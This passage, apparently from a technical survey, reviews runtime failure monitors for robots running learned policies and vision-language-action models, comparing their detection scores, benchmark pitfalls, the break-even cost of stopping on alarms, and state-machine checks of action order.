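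Those 24 hours would still cover only the conditions of one or two days. Over several months, grease ages, grippers wear, suppliers change and someone moves a fixture by a few millimetres. Each change can increase the reconstruction error without any fault in the process. Frequent retraining would keep false alarms down, but Hornung and colleagues point out that a detector constantly retrained on recent data will not detect wear. The change is too small at first to count as an anomaly, and by the time it is large, the training data already include it.

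Staged faults, such as a missing plug or a push on the arm, begin at a definite moment, so they also leave out this slow kind of damage. A bearing, for example, may deteriorate over weeks. The cumulative-sum test suits gradual changes, but it needs a fixed reference from when the machine was working properly, and plants that delete their old process data no longer have one.

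## Benchmark tests of monitors for learned robot policies

Most of the laboratory monitors compare a run with earlier runs of the same motion. A robot controlled by a learned policy has no programmed path, and several movements can be right. For example, it can stack three blocks in six orders, or go around a cup on the left or the right. A path far from the average recording may therefore be normal, and the average of the left and right paths would hit the cup.

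Such a policy plans in action chunks. It takes in camera images and the robot's state, outputs a short series of movements, executes only the first part and then plans again. In one common benchmark, the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, and the policy plans 16 steps ahead but executes 8. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned policy that also takes an instruction in words. Many current policies start each plan from random noise, so the same image can lead to different plans. Researchers have based monitors on disagreement between successive plans, on the spread among plans for the same image, and on unfamiliar patterns inside the network.

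### Disagreement between successive plans

When a policy plans 16 steps and executes 8 before replanning, the unused half of the old plan covers the same moments as the first half of the new one. If the two halves differ widely, the policy's plans are inconsistent. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents Sentinel, a monitor that checks for such inconsistencies and for a lack of progress on the task.

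Sentinel's consistency score is STAC (statistical temporal action consistency). It needs many sampled plans at each planning step, and it compares the overlapping parts of two successive batches with a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

D² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are plans from the old batch, y and y′ are plans from the new one, and k is a similarity that equals 1 for identical plans and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If all the old plans pass the cup on the left and all the new ones on the right, D² is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. If both batches pass on the left, it is 0. If the old plans were split evenly and the new ones all go left because the robot has now committed to that side, D² is ½ + 1 − 1 = ½, so the score rises although nothing is wrong. Römer and colleagues attribute STAC's poor results in three simulated tasks with several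 valid movements to this effect. STAC caught between 9% and 49% of failures in those tasks.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, propose a cheaper score, action chunk consistency, which compares only the plans that the policy has actually chosen:

score = average of |old position − new position| / range of the new plan

The average covers the overlapping steps and the gripper's three coordinates. Dividing by the range makes the score stricter during small, precise movements. A mismatch of 1 centimetre counts as 0.05 in a 20-centimetre sweep but as 0.5 in a 2-centimetre insertion. A minimum range keeps the score from becoming extremely large when the robot is almost still. Since a robot may replan for good reasons, the monitor smooths the score by adding 10% of the latest value to 90% of the previous smoothed score. A single disagreement therefore adds only a tenth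 of its value, while ten equal ones in a row bring the smoothed score to 65% of their value.

### Spread among the sampled plans

FIPER, the monitor by Römer and colleagues whose conformal thresholds appeared earlier, samples a batch of plans for the same image and measures how scattered they are. For each future step, it divides the space into cells and counts the share p of sampled gripper positions in each cell. The entropy of that step is

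E = −Σ p · log₂ p

and the score is the sum over all steps in the chunk. With 32 plans that all end in one cell, the entropy is 0. If half pass the cup on the left and half on the right, in two cells 20 centimetres apart, it is 1 bit. If the 32 plans are spread evenly over those 20 centimetres, each in its own cell, it is 5 bits.

The standard deviation would rank the last two cases in the opposite order. It is 10 centimetres for the two tight groups but only about 6 for the even spread, although the robot with two clear options is in far less trouble than the one with no clear plan. Entropy takes more computing time, because the policy has to produce dozens of plans instead of one. It is also less sensitive if the people who demonstrated the task moved inconsistently, because the plans in successful runs are then scattered too, which raises the threshold.

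### Unfamiliar patterns inside the network

A policy can also plan smoothly and consistently in a situation it has never seen. To detect this, FIPER uses random network distillation. Two small networks receive the policy's internal summary of the camera image. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its output on successful runs. The score is the distance between the two outputs:

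score = ‖prediction − target‖

The second network has learned to predict the random network's output on familiar images, but it predicts poorly on unfamiliar ones, so the distance between the two outputs grows. FAIL-Detect, a 2025 method by Xu and colleagues, trains a network to turn familiar summaries into standard Gaussian noise. The score is the squared length of the resulting vector, so summaries that land far from the centre count as unusual.

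Seligmann and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, which needs no second network. The monitor takes the features f in the policy's last layer and calculates

score = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

where μ is the mean of the features in the training data and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary and which of them vary together. Suppose two features have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If both are 2, the score is about 4. If one is 2 and the other −2, the score is 80, because features that normally rise together have moved apart. The monitor does this separately for each future step of the plan and keeps the highest value. It also starts the policy from the same random noise every time, so that differences in the features come from the camera image and not from the noise.

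Unlike these scores, SAFE, a 2025 method by Gu and colleagues, requires failed runs. According to *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026), SAFE trains a small network on runs labelled as successes or failures to turn the policy's hidden state into a risk score at each moment. Such a network can learn which unusual patterns lead to failure and which are harmless, but only for failures similar to those in its training data.

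### FIPER's trade-off between misses and false alarms

FIPER raises an alarm only when both the distillation score and the entropy, each summed over recent planning steps, exceed their thresholds, because an unfamiliar image or a moment of indecision can also occur in a successful run. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks and two real ones, in which a robot folded a rope into a pretzel shape and pushed a chair under a table. The results table compares two ways of combining the scores and two thresholds: the conformal band, and the time-varying threshold, which treats each time step separately and has no guarantee. The last column gives the average time of correct alarms as a share of the maximum run length.

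| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes passed | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Conformal band | 72% | 84% | 0.47 |
| Both scores | Time-varying | 91% | 65% | 0.30 |
| Either score | Conformal band | 98% | 18% | 0.08 |
| Either score | Time-varying | 100% | 5% | 0.02 |

With the time-varying threshold, accepting either score caught every failure, but mainly because the monitor stopped nearly every run, usually right at the start. To expose such results, Römer and colleagues introduced timestep-wise accuracy:

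accuracy = ½ · [average of (1 − t/T) over failed runs + share of successes passed]

Here t is the time of the alarm, T is the maximum length of a run, and a missed failure counts as 0. A monitor scores 0.5 if it always raises an alarm at the first step or never raises one. The version that caught every failure scores 0.51. Requiring both scores with the same threshold gives 0.65, the best result in the comparison. STAC reaches 0.57 and the FAIL-Detect score reaches 0.60.

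Passing 65% of successful runs without an alarm is still far too low a rate for most production lines. If a policy failed in one run out of 100, which is far less often than in the tests, this monitor would stop about 38 successful runs for each failure it caught, so fewer than 3% of its alarms would be real. Results also varied by task. In chair pushing, FIPER caught all failures and passed 93% of successes, but that test had only 20 runs. In the T-block task, it passed only 44% of successes. All the figures are probably somewhat better than they would be on a new task, because Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and threshold type by its results on these same tasks.

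Run length can also inflate results. A failing robot often keeps trying until time runs out, so a score summed over the whole run tends to be highest in failed runs even if it measures nothing useful. Römer and colleagues found that cumulative scores worked mainly for this reason and raised alarms late. Their monitor, FIPER, sums scores only over a window of recent steps. However, its best windows were 25 and 50 planning steps, and no run in the chair task lasted more than 22, so in that task FIPER also summed over the whole run. Its time-varying threshold should reduce the problem, since it compares a run with successful runs at the same moment.

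### Why the conformal band flagged 16% of successes

Römer and colleagues set the conformal band for target false-alarm rates of 1% to 10%, averaging 5.5%, and averaged the results. Even when an alarm required both scores to exceed their thresholds, the monitor flagged 16% of successful runs. The rate exceeded the target mainly because the guarantee does not cover changed conditions, and many test runs had different block sizes, target positions or starting positions. Such runs made up about 42% to 66% of successes in the simulated tasks and all successes in the two real tasks.

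Averaged over the five tasks, about three-quarters of the successes occurred under changed conditions. If the false-alarm rate was 5.5% for the other quarter, it must have been about 20% under changed conditions.

The small number of recorded runs probably contributed. Each real task had only ten successful runs for setting the threshold, and a band built from ten runs, as in the earlier example, cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 6 for a single score. Requiring both scores for an alarm lowers the actual rate by an unknown amount. Römer and colleagues suspect that more recorded runs, and separate ones for training and calibration, would help.

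A larger problem, which more recordings of the same scene would not solve, is that the guarantee on false alarms lapses when conditions change. A monitor would be most useful under those changed conditions because the policy fails more often there. In the simulated sorting task, the policy succeeded in 89% of runs under the original conditions and 57% under changed ones.

### VLA-FAIL on two policies

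FIPER's tests used policies trained for a single task. Seligmann and colleagues tested two large VLAs, X-VLA with 0.9 billion parameters and π0.5 with 3.6 billion, on six real tasks, such as stacking blocks and opening a drawer, and on the simulated benchmark LIBERO-Plus. Their monitor, VLA-FAIL, combines action chunk consistency with the Mahalanobis distance and raises an alarm if either exceeds its threshold.

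The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, recall is the share of failures caught, and the area summarises precision over all levels of recall. A perfect monitor scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of runs that fail. The table gives averages over the tasks.

| Score | X-VLA, real | π0.5, real | X-VLA, simulated | π0.5, simulated |
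|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of sampled plans | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| STAC | 0.48 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Action chunk consistency | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| VLA-FAIL (either of the last two) | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.72 |

VLA-FAIL did well with X-VLA but clearly worse with π0.5. On the real robot with π0.5, its scores ranged from 0.63 for a task with cups to 0.96 for stacking T-shaped parts. Some of the gap between the policies may come from how often each one fails. If π0.5 failed less often than X-VLA, an equally good monitor would score lower on it, because each alarm would be less likely to signal a real failure.

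Seligmann and colleagues conclude that only the combination is reliable across tasks, yet action chunk consistency alone has a slightly higher average in all four columns. The combination's advantage is speed. They measure it by penalized detection time, the share of the run that has passed when the alarm comes, or 1 if the monitor misses the failure. They average this over the levels of precision an operator might choose. In simulation with X-VLA, the combination reduced it from 0.27 to 0.18. With π0.5 it brought no gain, scoring 0.47 against 0.46 for consistency alone.

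STAC's results were the most erratic. With X-VLA, it was almost perfect in simulation and poor on the real robot, and with π0.5 it was the other way round. A user of X-VLA who relied on the simulated benchmark would therefore have chosen the worst of these scores for the real robot. The Mahalanobis distance also varied with the random noise chosen as its fixed starting point. For π0.5 in a kitchen task, its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.41 to 0.82.

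VLA-FAIL adds 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step, which takes 77 milliseconds for π0.5 and 136 for X-VLA. The scores that need 32 sampled plans were too slow to compute while the robot was running, so Seligmann and colleagues calculated them afterwards from recordings.

Scores of this kind are unlikely to catch a policy that is confidently wrong. Seligmann and colleagues give the examples of a robot that stops before finishing the task or ignores its instruction while its plans and internal features look normal. For these cases, Sentinel's other half uses a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, to judge whether the task is progressing. Römer and colleagues left such progress checks out of their comparison because they are slow and can recognise an error only once it is visible.

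### MIND and the causes of an alarm

An engineer can't tell from a single score what went wrong. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called MIND that also names the internal features behind an alarm. Each of a policy's activations, the numbers it computes internally, usually mixes several quantities. MIND separates them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a sum of many learned directions, only a few of which are active at any moment. A direction gets a name, such as "gripper closing next", if the named fact is true at least 90% of the time the direction is active, and this also holds in new runs.

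The monitor records how often each named feature has been active recently and how often it has switched on and off. It multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds them up. The contribution of one number z to an alarm is then

weight × (z − average z in successful runs)

so an engineer can rank the features by contribution. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, the policy has decided to close the gripper too early. Someone watching the robot could mistake this for a misjudgement of the bowl's position. To learn the weights, the monitor needs recordings of failed runs, unlike FIPER and VLA-FAIL.

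In four simulated tasks with π0.5, where the researchers displaced objects so that 30% of attempts failed, MIND reached an AUROC of 0.991, and a comparison monitor that used all the activations reached 0.988. That difference is within the margin of error. MIND raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs and caught 99% of failures, compared with 6% and 95% for the other monitor. The comparison monitor was the researchers' own alternative, so these results don't show that MIND is better than FIPER, SAFE or VLA-FAIL.

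The results on a real robot were much weaker. The AUROC was 0.70 for placing a pot and lid on a stove and 0.60 for stacking cups, and both margins of error included 0.5, the score expected from random guessing. A variant that Ahmed and colleagues had selected beforehand did better, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.70. On the stove task, it caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, and raised one false alarm. On the cup task, it caught every attempt that failed at the second cup but none that failed at the first.

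Ahmed and colleagues attribute the weak results to short recordings. The operator stopped a failing attempt after about two seconds, so only 9% to 14% of its frames showed the failure, compared with about 65% in simulated runs with the policy OpenVLA. Simulated robots that keep moving after they fail, until time runs out, give a monitor many more chances to detect the failure. In a factory, somebody would probably intervene early, as the operator did.

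The explanations were less reliable than the alarms. A language model turned the list of features into a short note, which named the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases with OpenVLA and 3 of 8 on the real stove task. Ahmed and colleagues found the notes mostly faithful to the recorded features and attributed the errors to the limited list of named concepts. For now, an engineer could use such a note as a hint about where to look, but would still have to check the recording.

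### When conditions change after calibration

SAFE's thresholds also depend on the robot working under the same conditions as in the recorded runs. To prepare SAFE for other conditions, Rajaprakash and colleagues put distracting objects into the scene, reworded the instructions and let the robot try again. They added these runs to the data used to train the risk score and set its threshold. They tested the resulting method, SAFECAST, in simulation and on a real Franka arm with new objects, clutter and different lighting.

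The table gives the F1 score, averaged over nine threshold settings and 30 repetitions. It includes a trivial monitor that raises an alarm in every run.

| Test | Always alarm | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Real robot, π0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Real robot, π0-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in every test. But on the real robot with the π0 policy, both had lower F1 scores than a trivial monitor that raises an alarm in every run. The trivial monitor scored 0.73, which implies that the policy failed in about 58% of runs. It does well because F1 doesn't count the successful runs that a monitor correctly allows to continue. When failures are this common, a high F1 is weak evidence that a monitor could be left on in practice.

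Rajaprakash and colleagues also report a "ROC-AUC", which rose from 0.26 to 0.38 for π0 and from 0.55 to 0.67 for π0-FAST on the real robot. These figures are not comparable with the AUROC values of other monitors because they come only from the threshold settings tested, and the trivial monitor gets 0 instead of the usual 0.5. A score of 0.38 is therefore not necessarily worse than guessing. The increases still support the narrower claim that varied data make this kind of monitor less fragile.

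The method still depends on the engineer anticipating what will change. Distracting objects and new wording are easy to add, but the engineer may not think of a worn gripper or a batch of slippery parts until the robot drops something.

### Labels for whole runs or for moments

Most of these benchmarks label a whole run as a success or a failure, so any alarm during a failed run counts as correct, even if it came before anything went wrong. If a monitor raises an alarm over a harmless shadow at second 3 and the robot drops a cup at second 20, the benchmark records a correct prediction made 17 seconds early. Measures that reward early alarms give this false alarm an even higher score.

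Ahmed and colleagues measured how often alarms came before the onset of a failure. They marked the onset at the last time the robot dropped the object, or at the time by which most successful runs had reached a stage that the failed run never reached, whichever was earlier. In two groups of simulated tasks with OpenVLA, 29% to 38% of the alarms from the monitor with all activations came before the onset. For a version of MIND, the share was 7% to 21% across the OpenVLA tasks. Some of these early alarms may have been real predictions, for example if the policy had misread the scene from the start, but labels for whole runs can't distinguish them from lucky guesses.

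Labelling the moment of onset also lets researchers test whether a monitor does more than track elapsed time. One simple rule raised an alarm once a run had lasted longer than 95% of successful runs. It reacted 49 to 158 steps after the onset, compared with 10 to 28 steps for MIND.

Seligmann and colleagues object that the moment of failure is arbitrary when a robot may try again. If it misses a cup twice and picks it up on the third attempt, the first miss was not a failure. If it misses five times and time runs out, a labeller could mark the first miss, the last one or any in between. Their penalized detection time is measured from the start of the run, which removes the need to choose, but it can't be used to identify alarms that came too early to have a cause. Reporting both measures would be more informative than reporting either alone.

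### Task failure is not the same as danger

In all these benchmarks, a run succeeds if the robot completes its task. In the T-block task, for example, a run fails if the block covers less than 90% of its target. In the pretzel task, it fails if the rope does not form the right shape within 70 planning steps. Neither failure could hurt anyone. But a run would count as a success if the robot knocked a worker's hand aside and then finished the job, so an alarm at the moment of contact would count as a false alarm.

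Suppose a robot succeeds in 80 of 100 runs and fails in 20, and one success and one failure include a dangerous movement. A monitor that flags only the 19 harmless failures has a detection rate of 95% and no false alarms, which would be among the best benchmark scores in the field. But it misses both dangerous runs.

Failure and danger are probably more closely linked than in this example. Seligmann and colleagues observed that action chunk consistency works well when an unfamiliar situation causes rapid, jerky motions. Such motions are more likely to hurt someone than repeated attempts at a failed grasp. Römer and colleagues recommend letting either of FIPER's scores raise the alarm where failures could endanger people. But neither group recorded contact forces or distances to people, so their results can't show how many dangerous movements the monitors would catch, or whether the alarms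 would come in time.

Delay is another obstacle to using these monitors to protect people. VLA-FAIL updates its score once per planning step, and with X-VLA the calculation alone takes 139 milliseconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 22 centimetres in that time, before the arm has begun to brake. Smoothing action chunk consistency over several planning steps adds more delay. The monitor is still fast enough to save a batch of parts, and simulated trials have examined whether stopping on such alarms is worthwhile. To protect a person, the robot still needs certified limits on speed, force and distance, and Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on their monitor alone around people.

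## Simulated trials of whether stopping on an alarm pays

The benchmarks for learned policies compare alarms with the outcomes of runs, but most don't test what happens if the robot acts on an alarm. Stopping may rescue a failing run, but it may also come too late or ruin a run that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of acting on alarms for software agents, which were language models carrying out tasks in several steps. Their monitor predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.94 and either undid the agent's last action or sent it a warning. These interventions hardly changed one agent's success rate and cut another's by 26 percentage points.

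Intervening raises the success rate only if

share of runs that fail > harm rate / (rescue rate + harm rate)

The rescue rate is the share of failing runs that the intervention saves, and the harm rate is the share of good runs that it ruins. If a monitor rescues 20% of failing runs and ruins 5% of good ones, it raises the success rate only when more than 20% of runs would otherwise fail. For a robot, this calculation doesn't include the time lost or the work of putting the objects back.

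### Restarting a run from a saved state

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, took these drawbacks into account. They ran two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmarks for 1,562 episodes (complete runs), of which 262 failed. Every 8 or 10 steps, they saved the full state of the simulator and the policy so that they could return to the same moment and try different responses, which would be very hard with a real robot. They ran 128,340 of these restarts, which they call branches.

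In some branches the policy continued. In others, the arm first carried out a scripted recovery, in which it froze, put down anything it was holding and drew back before the policy tried again. The script used 20 or 30 of the 220 steps allowed for the whole attempt. Small random errors in the arm's movements made repeated branches differ. The researchers ran four branches per response from each saved state, and 16 in borderline cases. They called a state recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%, which requires at least three successes in four branches.

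They calculated the cost of a stop followed by a reset but did not simulate one. A reset ends the attempt and starts a new one, which has the same chance of failing.

### How many failures the robot could still recover from

OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 episodes on LIBERO-Plus. Only 14 of them contained a state from which the policy could recover by continuing. Allowing scripted recovery as well raised the number to 34. In the other 32, neither response was good enough from any saved state, so even a perfectly timed alarm could only have saved time.

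The last recoverable state also came early, at a median of step 44 of 220 under continuation and step 64 with scripted recovery. In runs where the robot later dropped the object, the last recoverable state under continuation typically came 34 steps before the drop, so a monitor that triggered only at the drop would have been too late.

The script did not always help. With π0.5, 25 of 55 failures were recoverable under either response. With a version of OpenVLA-OFT that the researchers had weakened with larger movement errors, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 of 87 to 41. It may have used up time that the policy needed, or released an object that the gripper was holding well. In a side test with π0.5, giving each restart a fresh time allowance changed the classification of 29 of the 55 failures. Whether a robot can recover therefore depends on its situation, the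 available response and the time left.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

Stopping a run that cannot succeed still saves the time the robot would have spent on it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how many false alarms this saving can pay for. They measure all costs in resets, so one reset costs 1. The formula uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Share of attempts that fail without a monitor |
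| d | Share of failures that the monitor detects |
| c | Cost of one time step |
| T_f, T_s | Average length of a failed and a successful attempt, in steps |
| t_d, t_fa | Average time of a correct alarm and of a false alarm, in steps |
| C_never | Average cost per completed task if nothing ever stops the robot early |

Without a monitor, there are on average p/(1 − p) failed attempts for each success. Each of them costs its running time and a reset, so

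C_never = c·T_s + [p/(1 − p)] · (1 + c·T_f)

A correct alarm saves c(T_f − t_d), the running time between the alarm and the end of the attempt. It does not save the reset, because the failed attempt would have needed one anyway. A false alarm saves the remaining running time of a good attempt, but adds a reset and a new attempt. Its extra cost is Δ + C_never, where

Δ = 1 + c(t_fa − T_s)

(Strictly, T_s in this line is the average length of the successful attempts that the monitor interrupts.) Correct alarms occur in a share p·d of attempts and false alarms in a share (1 − p)·f, where f is the false-alarm rate. Setting the total saving equal to the total extra cost gives the break-even rate:

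f* = [p/(1 − p)] · d · c(T_f − t_d) / (Δ + C_never)

Suppose that 10% of attempts fail, the monitor detects 90% of the failures, and one step counts as 0.002 resets. A failed attempt lasts 220 steps and a successful one 100. Correct alarms come at step 120 and false ones at step 60. C_never is then 0.2 + 0.16 = 0.36, and Δ is 0.92. In 1,000 attempts, the monitor stops 90 failures and saves the equivalent of 0.2 resets on each, or 18 in total. Each false alarm adds the equivalent of C_never + Δ = 1.28 resets, so about 14 false alarms, or 1.6% of the 900 good attempts, cancel that saving.

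### Real monitors against the break-even rate

In the study itself, a typical successful run counted as a tenth of a reset. The table shows the results on LIBERO-Plus for a monitor that raises an alarm when the gripper has hardly moved for some time. The researchers set its threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that fail | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Failures detected | 88% | 52% |
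| Average step of a correct alarm | 133 | 129 |
| Break-even rate for an ideal detector | 2.8–3.3% | 2.0–2.4% |
| Break-even rate for this monitor | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 7.3% | 7.0% |

Even with an ideal detector, which identifies every failure at the first step, stopping on an alarm is worthwhile only if false alarms occur in no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of good runs. The real monitor raised at least seven times as many false alarms as its own limit allowed. With OpenVLA-OFT, it added 0.08 resets per completed task, an increase of 28%.

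The other monitors did no better with these two policies. One based on the spread among π0.5's sampled plans raised false alarms in 2.3% of good runs, but using it still had a slightly higher estimated cost than never stopping. When the researchers instead chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response never raised an alarm in the test runs.

The monitors did much better on the usual measures. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied five of these, including AUROC and the detection-time measure of Seligmann and colleagues, to 15 combinations of monitor and test set. The monitors passed in 61 of the 75 results, but they passed the cost comparison with never stopping in none of the 15 combinations. The test sets overlap, so the 75 results are not independent.

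Part of the disagreement comes from run length, which had already inflated scores in the FIPER tests. Every failed run lasted the full 220 steps, so a step counter reached an AUROC of 1.000. When the researchers scored only the early part of each run, the AUROC of the monitor in the table fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

With the weakened policies, stopping on alarms from a monitor modelled on SAFE reduced the total time in three of six evaluations, most clearly where 34% of attempts failed. That failure rate means 0.52 failed attempts per success, compared with 0.16 for the ordinary OpenVLA-OFT, so correct alarms can save far more time. Using scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the time added by stopping by a factor of 3 to 13, but this was not enough to show a benefit with the two ordinary policies.

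The monitor in the table still produced a net loss when a reset was counted as equal to two typical successful runs instead of ten. Putting its published figures into the formula suggests that it would be worthwhile only if a reset counted as less than about 80% of a successful run. That may be realistic for a robot that can just pick up the next part, but not where someone has to walk over and rearrange the scene.

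### When failures cause damage

RESCUE's model does not count damage. The following calculations add it and are not part of the published study. Suppose every undetected failure does harm equal to one reset, and an alarm always prevents that harm. In the worked example, C_never rises to about 0.47, each correct alarm saves 1.2 resets instead of 0.2, and the break-even rate rises from 1.6% to about 8.6%. For the monitor in the table with OpenVLA-OFT, the break-even rate would rise from 1.0% to about 11%, which is above the actual rate of 7.3%. Harm equal to about 0.6 resets per failure would be enough to make that monitor worthwhile.

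The average harm per failure can equal one reset even if few failures break anything. For example, this happens if one failure in 100 destroys a gripper worth 100 resets and the others do no damage. A study with 262 failures would contain only two or three such events, so a factory would have to estimate their cost from other records.

Stopping on the alarms of a very sensitive monitor is worthwhile only when failures do much more harm. With the other figures from the worked example unchanged, the either-score rule of Römer and colleagues, with its 93% detection rate and 57% false alarms, would be worthwhile only if the average failure did at least as much harm as about 18 resets.

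### How late an alarm can still help

These figures hold only if the alarm comes before the damage. Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026), in *PREFAIL*, directly measured the last moment at which an emergency stop could prevent a fall when a robot arm carries an object on a flat tray at full speed. They replayed each run that ended in a fall and stopped the arm halfway through. If the object stayed on the tray, they tried a later stop, and if it fell, an earlier one, halving the interval each time. They did this in simulation and with a real UR5 arm, where someone had to reset the scene for each replay.

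Shangguan and colleagues' monitor tracks how the object moves relative to the tray. In 254 real runs with the smallest of three networks, 94% of its alarms were correct and in time, and they came on average 93% of the way to the deadline. Shangguan and colleagues regard 100% as ideal because the robot then completes as much of the task as possible. But if the deadline is 0.6 seconds into the run, an alarm at 93% leaves only 42 milliseconds for the stop signal to take effect. They also report that the monitor found 98.5% of failures, but they count late alarms as false alarms rather than missed failures, so this figure leaves out the failures it detected too late.

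In one demonstration, the robot slowed down instead of stopping as the risk rose. At full speed, the run should have taken 1.2 seconds, but the object fell after 0.86 seconds. With the monitor, the robot finished in 1.3 seconds, while moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8. A false alarm is much easier to accept if it adds a tenth of a second than if it requires a reset.

For a learned policy, the deadline also depends on how fast it can produce a new plan. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated mobile robot in a kitchen. The robot's policy normally carries out five seconds of movement before it takes in a new image. The monitor predicts what the cameras should record during those movements and raises an alarm if the actual images differ too much from the prediction. The policy then takes about 0.3 seconds to replace the rest of the plan.

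Liu and colleagues counted an alarm as timely only if the robot could start the new plan while at least one of the repairs they tested could still save the run. At a false-alarm rate of about 5% per run, 78% of disturbed runs that would otherwise fail got a timely alarm, typically with 1.3 seconds to spare. Larger disturbances were easier to detect, but only 42% of them were recoverable, compared with 90% of light ones.

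Responding slowly to an alarm can be worse than ignoring it. With no delay in replanning, the robot completed 56% of the disturbed runs. This fell to 48% with a delay of 0.3 seconds and 31% with a delay of one second. When the robot ignored the alarm and waited for its next regular plan, it completed 34%.

In runs without staged disturbances, the repairs rescued 21.6% of failures and harmed 2.7% of successes. By the rule from the study of software agents, such repairs increase the overall success rate if more than about 11% of runs would fail without them. The policy alone failed in 39% of runs, and the monitor raised its success rate from 61% to 69%. Replanning at fixed intervals, with about the same number of plans per run, reached 65%, so roughly half of the gain did not require an alarm.

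### What the cost comparison leaves out

The RESCUE and CheckVLA trials were simulated, and a real arm may damage a part or jam during a recovery that works in software. All of RESCUE's failures were tasks that ran out of time. Its main results use the same penalty for every reset, although putting back a cube may take seconds and cleaning up a broken jar much longer. A factory can replace these assumptions with its own figures, because the formula uses only ordinary records of run lengths, alarms and outcomes.

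None of the trials included injuries, so their break-even rates do not apply to stops that protect people. Those stops may be necessary even if the interruptions are a greater loss than the failed tasks they prevent.

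## Tests of monitors that check the order of actions

A monitor that checks the order of a task's steps can sometimes prevent damage by blocking a command before the robot carries it out. Every speed, force and position can be normal even when an action comes out of order, as in the earlier lathe example.

Suppose an arm grips a part on a conveyor, lifts it, moves it to a tray and releases it. In one cycle, the gripper opens 200 millimetres before the tray and the part falls. The gripper's speed and the arm's path are normal, and a joint torque monitor would register the missing weight only after the drop. The commands are also in the correct order of grip, lift, move and release. The log shows the error only if it also records when the arm arrives at the tray. The normal order is then grip, lift, move, arrive and release, but in the faulty cycle the release comes before the arrival.

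### A list of permitted steps

A state machine lists which steps may follow each step. Engineers can add conditions and time limits, as in this invented list for the arm.

| Current step | Permitted next step | Condition | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip | Lift | Part in the gripper | 0.5 s |
| Grip | Release, to try again | Gripper closed on nothing | 0.5 s |
| Lift | Move | Part clear of the conveyor | 1.0 s |
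| Move | Arrive | Tool within 5 mm of the tray position | 2.5 s |
| Arrive | Release | Arm at a standstill | 0.5 s |
| Release | Grip | Next part in place | None |

The list does not allow a release straight after "move", so the monitor blocks the command and stops the arm with the part still in the gripper. This works only if the command passes through the monitor. If the gripper opens because it loses air pressure, there is no command to block, and the monitor needs a sensor on the gripper to detect the error.

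Time limits catch steps that never end. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (Colledanchise, 2021) describes a state machine that checks whether a mobile robot reaches its destination within a set time. This check could detect thieves who keep putting boxes in front of a delivery robot until it turns into an alley. Each detour is a normal response to an obstacle, and only the total time is unusual.

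Molina, Santamaria and Carrera (2021), in *Programming Robot Behaviors with Execution Management Functions*, built similar checks into software for drones. Each behaviour, such as taking off or following a path, has functions that check whether the situation is suitable, whether the drone is making progress and whether it has reached its goal. For example, a drone must be on the ground before it takes off, and flying away from its destination counts as wrong progress. When a behaviour ends, the software reports the cause, such as a timeout or a changed situation. The experiments measured the load on the computer but not the share of faults that the checks catch.

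### Transition probabilities

A program can also learn the usual order from recordings. Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 grips. The arm lifted the part after 970 of them. After the other 30, the gripper had missed, so it opened and tried again. Each of the remaining steps was always followed by the same step. The program estimates the probability of each transition from these counts and scores the transition as the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A transition that never occurred would have an infinite score, so the program first adds one to every count. It then adds up the transition scores to get the score of a whole sequence.

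| Sequence | Probability of the rarest transition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal cycle | 97% | 0.05 |
| One missed grip, then a normal cycle | 3.1% | 3.5 |
| Release before arrival | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| Two missed grips, then a normal cycle | 3.1%, twice | 7.0 |

A threshold of 5 would catch the early release. It would also stop the arm after two missed grips in a row, which score slightly higher but delay the work by only a few seconds. This would happen in about one cycle in 1,100, or once every nine hours at 120 cycles an hour.

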